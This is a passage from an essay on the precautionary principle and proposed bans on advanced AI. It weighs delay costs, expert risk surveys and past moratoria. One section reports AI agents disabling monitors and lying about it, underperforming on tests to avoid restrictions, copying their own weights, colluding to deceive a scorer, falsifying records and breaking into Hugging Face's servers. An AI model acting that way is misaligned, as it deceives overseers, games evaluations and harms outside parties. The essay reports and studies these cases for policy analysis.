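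Rules for particular uses also don't cover any harm a system does before it is deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about medical or financial AI would not have applied to them.

### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would prevent N deaths a year, delaying it by T years would allow N × T deaths that it would have prevented. Sunstein calls the benefits lost through such precautions "opportunity benefits". The delay may also lower the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of reduction would prevent an expected 80 million deaths, so the delay would save more people than it lost if it lowered the chance by more than N × T ÷ 8 billion.

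The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The table uses that number as an upper limit for N, along with two smaller ones.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Length of delay | Lives the delay costs | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify it |
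|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 year | 1 million | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10 years | 10 million | 0.13 percentage points |
| 10 million | 1 year | 10 million | 0.13 percentage points |
| 10 million | 10 years | 100 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| 62 million | 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 62 million | 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |

Even if AI would end all death at once, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9. A ten-year delay would have to lower it from 10 per cent to about 2, and if the risk were only 5 per cent, even eliminating it would not justify waiting that long. This is a serious argument against long delays, but only for someone who expects AI to bring almost miraculous improvements in health. If AI would save a million lives a year, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile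 if it lowered the risk of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point.

For a ban on superintelligence alone, N includes only the deaths that less capable AI would not prevent.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent system, if it does not kill them, would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the chance of extinction is *x*, launching the system at once gives a longer expected life than never launching it when:

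(1 - *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares launching now with never launching at all. Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of death in return for a small chance of living 1,400 years, and Bostrom himself observes that most would refuse even a coin toss between dying now and doubling the years they have left. He goes on to consider waiting while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

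(m₀ - m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent and m₁ at about 0.07 per cent. He would launch once the risk fell to about 19 per cent if research cuts it by a tenth each year, or to about 3 per cent if research halves it each year, because waiting then achieves more. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

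| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people die in old age rather than at an even rate throughout life. By Bostrom's own count of daily deaths, only about 0.8 per cent of people die each year. If the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the formula recommends launching when it reaches about 6 per cent using this lower death rate, instead of 19. If the risk today were 10 per cent, the formula would then recommend waiting about four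 and a half years, whereas the 2.5 per cent death rate implies no wait.

He also suggests moving quickly until there is a system that might be dangerous, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn only so much before they have such a system, but once they have it, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their work. This is a more careful version of More's point about learning. It depends on researchers being able to contain the system while they study it, and on its owners being willing to wait.

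One of the complications Bostrom discusses strengthens the case for a narrow ban. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for it might be best, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. Less capable AI might help produce such medicine.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse its exclusive concern for people now alive as his all-things-considered view.

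### If future generations count

Counting future people makes delay much easier to justify. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Even if AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 130 if only people now alive are counted. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they make extinction less likely.

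Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these against the danger of launching AGI too early. In his model, people should wait until another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more than that year's chance of extinction from other causes. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

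Defenders of precaution often reply that a delay is not a permanent loss, because the cures still arrive and benefit every later generation. This is right for humanity as a whole, but for someone who dies of cancer during the delay, the loss is as permanent as extinction would have been. Supporters of a permanent ban also can't make this reply, because under such a ban the cures would never arrive. If AI would have prevented 62 million deaths a year, a permanent ban would result in eight billion preventable deaths in about 130 years.

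### The Trump administration

The US administration opposes a slowdown mainly because it wants to stay ahead of China. In September 2026, two days after Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slower pace, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump and his allies dismissed the AI leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

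Trump chose voluntary measures instead. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it using Trump's own phrase, "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the controls, and hire outside auditors. The same day, Trump ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), put keeping America in the lead first among the force's tasks.

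The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological dangers and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

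Clayton has since sounded stricter than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he holds developers responsible if their systems break into websites, and the task force is considering requiring them to report such incidents. He also wants to avoid "holding people back". His position is close to Thierer's, which lets people experiment and holds them responsible for any damage afterwards. Compulsory reporting would help the government learn from errors, but it would not stop a company from making an error that kills everyone.

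Trump's position has hardly changed. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to be careful with its "bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any "globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* instead has him opposing "robust regulation", which would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones. Yet his administration will restrict AI in advance when it fears a rival. Days before the summit, it had announced new licensing rules for data centres in five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely.

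In early December the Force met the AI companies to discuss carrying out the accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. An independent committee will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord, and they want it to meet by 31 January 2027.

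## Does advanced AI meet the conditions for precaution?

Gardiner sets four conditions for using maximin: the threat is credible, there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about the potential gains, and they could hardly accept the worst outcome. Extinction meets the last condition. The other three depend on facts about AI, and most of the best evidence on them dates from 2026. Under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, it also matters whether people could undo the effects of AI or of a ban.

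### Whether the threat is credible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, is the fullest review of the evidence. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to computers, money or infrastructure to do harm. Some experts think the result could be human extinction, while others think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

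Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, though early signs of them had appeared in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks.

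The review used only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the attack, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed the attack from messages and from about 1,300 records of individual agents.

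OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve some hidden data, the "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a store of software packages that the others could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

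Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the flags would probably have passed. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. One of them handed out work to the rest, and "recruiters" talked agents with little time left into wrecking their own tasks for an experiment. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack.

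Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent took part. The online version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes one agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious.

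The table compares the abilities that an escaping system would need with the evidence for each.

| Ability | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans | Hundreds of agents divided up work for several days | They never found a general way to deceive the scorer in the period studied |
| Hiding its actions | About 7 per cent of the agents studied falsified records of their commands | The known cases were small tests, and no agent is known to have erased earlier records |
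| Persuasion | Recruiters talked agents into sacrificing their tasks | They were persuading other agents, not people |
| Surviving a shutdown | A model copied its own code and weights in a laboratory | Models failed other steps, such as identity checks |

The July attack is good evidence of the tendency that Bengio and colleagues listed as a requirement. Nobody told the agents to cooperate or to attack another company, yet most of those that had the chance did both. OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the behaviour in July was not isolated. The attack also shows that agents can achieve more together than one could alone, which matters because safety tests often examine one model at a time.

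The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to harm people. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later, although the break-in to OpenAI's systems lasted longer. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is what a legislator would most like to know. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records, and OpenAI decided what they could investigate.

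Developers generally rate the danger from their present models as low. Anthropic gave that rating to the risk of misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, meaning that the model would pursue aims its makers did not intend. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agrees about today's models but personally puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The two judgements are consistent because the second concerns systems that nobody has built. Ratings of present models depend partly on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A low rating is therefore only moderately reassuring, even about the model it covers.

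Some researchers think the danger is closer, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Sceptics point to the missing steps between breaking into a computer and killing everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, suggests that a much more capable system might trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks the attempt would probably fail, because the ingredients, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right.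 He says that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

Khlaaf's objection applies more to the prediction of extinction than to the claims behind it. Researchers can test whether agents deceive their overseers, copy themselves or resist being shut down, and some of the results are worrying. Xing's objection is more specific and harder to answer, although it concerns only one route to catastrophe. Overall, the evidence seems to meet the European Commission's requirement of "reasonable grounds for concern", and it is far better than the evidence for grey goo ever was. But the claim that loss of control would end in extinction still rests on reasoning about future systems.

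A sceptic should take that claim much more seriously if an agent, without being told to, kept itself running on outside computers after people had tried to remove it. Someone convinced of the danger should worry less if several generations of more capable agents were given impossible tasks and an easy way to cheat, and reported the problem instead, provided they couldn't tell they were being tested.

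### Whether anyone knows the probability

The research group AI Impacts conducted the best-known survey in 2023, among 2,778 AI researchers. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely respondents thought it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

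Two newer sources report surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports the results of an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 answers to this question) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
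| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if it progresses rapidly |
| Cybernews, 2026 (103 answers) | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |

These figures estimate different things. Survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but people could not recover from permanent disempowerment, even though it might kill nobody. The 10 per cent forecast is also conditional on AI being able to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, which the forecasters may think unlikely.

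Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median for AI Impacts' respondents is "something like" 10 per cent. That is double the median for the question above. Answers do vary between questions about similar outcomes. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

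People who agree to answer may also be unusually worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He complained that many of them assume the point of view of people who already fear extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they wrote to every author they could reach from leading publications, paid respondents and kept the topic out of the invitation. These sensible precautions do not help with people who, like Dietterich, decline after seeing the questions.

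The selection of respondents can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard that answered a similar question before hearing any of the speakers. Its mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the researchers. Selection could also lower estimates, because people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to make a career of it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.

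Researchers' estimates of when AI will equal people have also been unstable. The median estimate moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. People whose views on timing can change that much in a year probably do not have very firm views on the danger.

Some people who estimate the risks of AI acknowledge the limits of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton says that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but he considers 10 per cent not unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, cautions that its probabilities summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated against real events.

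Experts can disagree about a risk without facing Knightian uncertainty. Doctors may disagree about a patient's chance of recovery, for example, but the average of their estimates may be quite accurate because they have seen similar patients. Nobody has seen a machine similar to advanced AI, and AI experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the forecasts removes the disagreement but not the ignorance the experts all share.

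Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the earlier invented example, a ban on superintelligence alone was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above about 2 per cent, and a ban on all AI was worthwhile if it was above about 9 per cent. The AI Impacts median of 5 per cent would justify only the narrow ban, while the mean of 16.2 per cent would justify both. This assumes that a ban would remove all of the danger, and none of the surveys covered whether it would.

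Suppose a legislator can say only that the chance is between 3 and 20 per cent. She doesn't need a single probability to decide on the narrow ban, because it is the better choice throughout that range. If her range were 0.1 to 1 per cent, the ban would be the worse choice throughout. Her uncertainty matters only if the range includes 2 per cent. Under Stewart's rule, she should then choose the ban, because building superintelligence does much worse at the upper end. The drawback is that anyone who persuades her to take a high estimate seriously has largely decided the matter.

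Advanced AI comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition, because none of the surveys gives a reliable probability. But they do give some information, which someone following maximin would ignore. It seems better to use a range of perhaps 1 to 20 per cent than a single figure or none.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about nearer, smaller disasters, such as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent. A good record on dozens of such questions should lead even people who dismiss all these numbers to trust the forecasters more. Anyone who relies on the numbers should reconsider if experts continue to give very different answers to slightly different wordings.

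### Whether people could do without the gains

The same panel of experts provides some of the best evidence on Gardiner's condition about gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, its forecasters expect more wealth, a ten-year rise in life expectancy, and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

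Most people would care about gaining ten more years of life. If all eight billion people now alive gained ten years, they would gain 80 billion years in total. This assumption is generous, because the old would gain less than the young. If humanity went extinct, the same people would lose about 320 billion years, using Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years each. The gain would therefore outweigh any increase in extinction risk of less than 25 percentage points, or 2.5 points for each extra year of life.

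That calculation assumes that all ten years would come from superintelligence. If less capable AI would supply nine of them, a ban on superintelligence would give up only one year, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. If less capable AI would supply only five, the ban would have to lower the risk by more than 12.5 points. Unless one also counts future generations, the case for a narrow ban depends at least as much on how many of the ten years require superintelligence as on the probability of disaster.

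The forecasts do not separate the gains from AI that a ban would allow from the gains from AI that it would prohibit. The panel's rapid scenario describes AI that equals or surpasses the best people, so it includes both kinds. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. Comparing the two scenarios shows what better AI might be worth, but not how much of the benefit requires AI that surpasses the best people.

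There is some reason to think that less capable AI would supply a large part of the benefits expected from advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use current AI in healthcare and scientific research. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), such systems have also helped answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. A superintelligent system might suggest far better drugs, but they would still have to be tested in people, and a trial of a treatment for ageing would have to wait for the patients to age.

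This reverses Xing's objection. If cells and laboratories are too hard to work with for a machine to produce a plague easily, the same difficulty shouldQ keep it from producing cures easily. People who think physical obstacles make extinction unlikely should therefore expect less from superintelligence, while those who expect it to end most disease within a few years should worry more about what else it could make. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to argue that humans would help with the cures but not with a plague. That is a reasonable argument, although Larsen suggested that people might be tricked into helping to make a plague.

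The benefits to income are even less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about whether AI will affect the economy modestly or transform it. Some expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Superintelligence might therefore make the world much richer while leaving many workers worse off, unless governments redistributed the gains. The institute's panel also did not expect greater wealth to bring happiness, as the title of its forecast suggests.

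Advanced AI might also protect people against other catastrophes, such as pandemics, and under maximin that protection would count against a ban. The panel's forecasts give this argument little support. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly, at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent for one related to AI. The typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the danger to AI. These forecasts should already allow for any protection AI would provide, so the experts seem to regard AI as a greater source of catastrophe than everything else combined. They were not asked about superintelligence specifically, and it might protect people better than the AI they had in mind, but its supporters would have to give reasons for thinking so.

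Currently, advanced AI as a whole clearly fails Gardiner's condition, because ten years of life are too much to give up lightly. Superintelligence, considered separately, might meet it. The case for banning only superintelligence would weaken if the most capable systems began to find treatments that slightly weaker ones had repeatedly missed with the same data and laboratories. It would strengthen if further increases in capability stopped producing better medicine because the delays were all in clinical trials.

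### What people could undo

Extinction is irreversible, but building a dangerous system need not be. A company can stop running a model on its own computers, and a government can order it to. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. But Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights may therefore be a more definite point of no return than building the model.

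A system that escaped would be even harder to deal with, but the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use includes cases in which people could regain control with extreme losses. Shutting down much of the internet for a month would do terrible harm, but people would recover. The July attack did not cause a permanent loss of control, though advocates of a ban sometimes treat any escape as permanent. However, it is poor evidence that people could stop the next attack, because the agents had made no serious effort to stay beyond reach.

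The case for banning AI now depends heavily on whether smaller disasters would come first. Some members of the institute's panel expected warning events to lead governments to intervene before AI could kill a tenth of humanity; others did not. If warnings are likely, governments can wait for one before imposing a ban. But a capable system might have reason to avoid giving any warning, and Bengio and colleagues already describe models that behave differently when they detect a test. Warnings also help only if people act on them. OpenAI tightened its controls in response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the US government did not move to slow development.

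A ban is easier to undo in principle, because a legislature can repeal it and researchers could return to methods they had already published. But repeal would not bring back anyone who had died for lack of a treatment that AI could have helped develop. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. Companies, officials and campaigners adapt to a law and acquire reasons to keep it, so a ban could remain in place after the evidence no longer supported it.

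The losses from a ban would nevertheless build up gradually, and governments could stop them in any year by lifting the ban, whereas extinction could not be reversed. This is a good reason to accept some unnecessary delay, but not an unlimited amount.

If the time needed to contain mistakes with AI grew from days to months as systems became more capable, it would be hard to justify confidence that such mistakes will remain correctable. There would be less reason to fear that any ban would become permanent if governments imposed a halt until certain conditions were met, then lifted it when they were.

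## What past bans and moratoria achieved

People would have less reason to fear that an AI ban might become permanent if past halts had usually ended once the reason for them was gone. Biologists stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974 and agreed to resume most of them the next year, but European restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted since the late 1990s. The record also helps to test Sunstein's claim that precautions create dangers of their own, and the view of many defenders of precaution that governments act too late far more often than too soon.

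### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Sunstein expected a country that gave up nuclear power to burn more coal. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors too, and power companies burned more fossil fuel to replace them. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died as a result.

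After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuel, and economists studied the resulting deaths from cold rather than smoke. Fossil fuel cost more than running the reactors, so electricity prices rose, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. People used less electricity, and in very cold weather more of them died. Prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power, so the economists could check whether deaths in cold weather also rose most there. Comparing the years before and after the accident would have been much weaker evidence, because the disaster changed much else in Japan.

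Neidell and colleagues studied the rise in electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If prices had the same effect elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. The evacuation around the Fukushima plant led to 1,232 deaths, and radiation killed almost nobody. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production "has contributed to more deaths than the accident itself".

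But the accident had already happened when the government shut down the reactors, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those from any further accident it might have prevented. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance of another accident by 2014 if the reactors kept running. The shutdown's 4,600 deaths would be justified only if that accident would have killed at least 46,000 people, far more than the first one did. Someone who feared a meltdown close to Tokyo might believe an accident could be that deadly, but would have to argue for it.

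The study supports Sunstein's claim better than his own evidence did. He relied on disputed estimates of how many deaths follow from a given loss of income, whereas Neidell and colleagues estimated the effects of one actual decision. It is still a single estimate, and it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) gave the journal version a narrower title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. This title suits the evidence better, because the study shows that one precaution caused deaths but doesn't show that precautions usually do more harm than good.

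### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency has collected evidence for the opposite worry, that regulators fail to act on warnings. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) told the history of hazards such as asbestos. The editors asked each author when the first credible warning came and what regulators did about it, according to the concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*. The 14 case studies describe regulators who failed to act, with costly results, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

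These histories show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often it is, because the editors chose dangers that turned out to be real. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they thought suitable, so Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for some. Their review appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

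### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had described as excessive precaution. Four of them met the paper's definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted against a suspected danger and that later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the danger did not exist.

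| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution risked creating another danger | 6 | Limits on nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat |
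| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner's review damages the critics' credibility, since what they called false alarms included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. But it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because it started from a list of complaints, most of them from four works, rather than a sample of regulations. Nobody knows how many needless rules, or how many sensible ones, drew no complaint.

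Their definition also requires only that a danger exist, not that the response be worthwhile. They count aflatoxins as a real danger, citing Majone, who objected to the cost of the European limit but never denied that aflatoxins are harmful. They also list asbestos in schools, although Sunstein's complaint was that parents had overreacted to a very small risk. Japan's reactor shutdown would not count as a false alarm either, however many people died of cold, because reactors can release radiation.

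The agency that sponsored the review had sided with precaution. In the volume's chapter *More or less precaution?*, it attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who fail to acknowledge their own ignorance. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they list every case so that others can check. Even so, their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than their evidence. They can reasonably conclude that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but not that needless precautions are rare or cheap.

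### What the four real ones cost

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford's advisers thought it was "better to be safe than sorry", and he decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because vaccinated people were developing a rare nerve disease more often than others. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

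Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew, and the death tolls support their view. If 40 million vaccinations led to six deaths, 200 million would have led to about 30, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans. If we count only deaths and assume that the vaccine worked, a 1 in 1,100 chance of a similar pandemic was enough to justify vaccinating everyone. A precaution can therefore be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

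One member of the advisory committee also suggested a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the head of the disease control agency privately rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long, and the committee never discussed it properly. He may have been right about the delay, but the president's advisers should have heard the argument.

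The other false alarms were extra maize planted in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, and the American regulator's reluctance to permit irradiated food. Only the last resembles a ban. The regulator withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies found harm, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. This counts against Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that governments may quickly catch needless restrictions. They add that the ban hardly affected consumers, because food companies could make up for less irradiation with better hygiene.

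### A halt that scientists lifted

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally make a harmless microbe dangerous. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend some of this work. The experiments the group thought most dangerous, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, were those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

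The halt was meant to give scientists time to meet and assess the risks, and they met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The safest experiments required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating. The riskiest permitted experiments required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of the air and waste. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including work with genes for toxins and with highly dangerous microbes, had to wait until containment improved. The rules were to start strict and change as scientists learned more.

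Nobody had proved that the research was safe. Berg and colleagues wrote that "few, if any" of the participants thought it free of risk, and some well-known scientists openly opposed the decision. The halt would probably have lasted much longer under a condition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires broad scientific consensus on safety. The participants could sort the experiments by danger and begin with the least dangerous, so they did not need a consensus that every experiment was safe.

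Thirty years later, Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the scientists who had seen no danger were right, since researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. He still considered the conference a success, because it won the public's trust and avoided restrictive laws. Berg organised the conference, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and nobody can know what would have happened without the rules. But the halt lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field, so even if it was unnecessary, it delayed little research.

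Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop promising research and later resume it, but not that a halt can prevent a catastrophe, because the research probably would not have caused one.

### A halt that lasted

Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Since 2015 its member states have been able to ban farmers from growing them, without having to show that the crops are dangerous, and most have done so. The restrictions are far from complete, because Europe's livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

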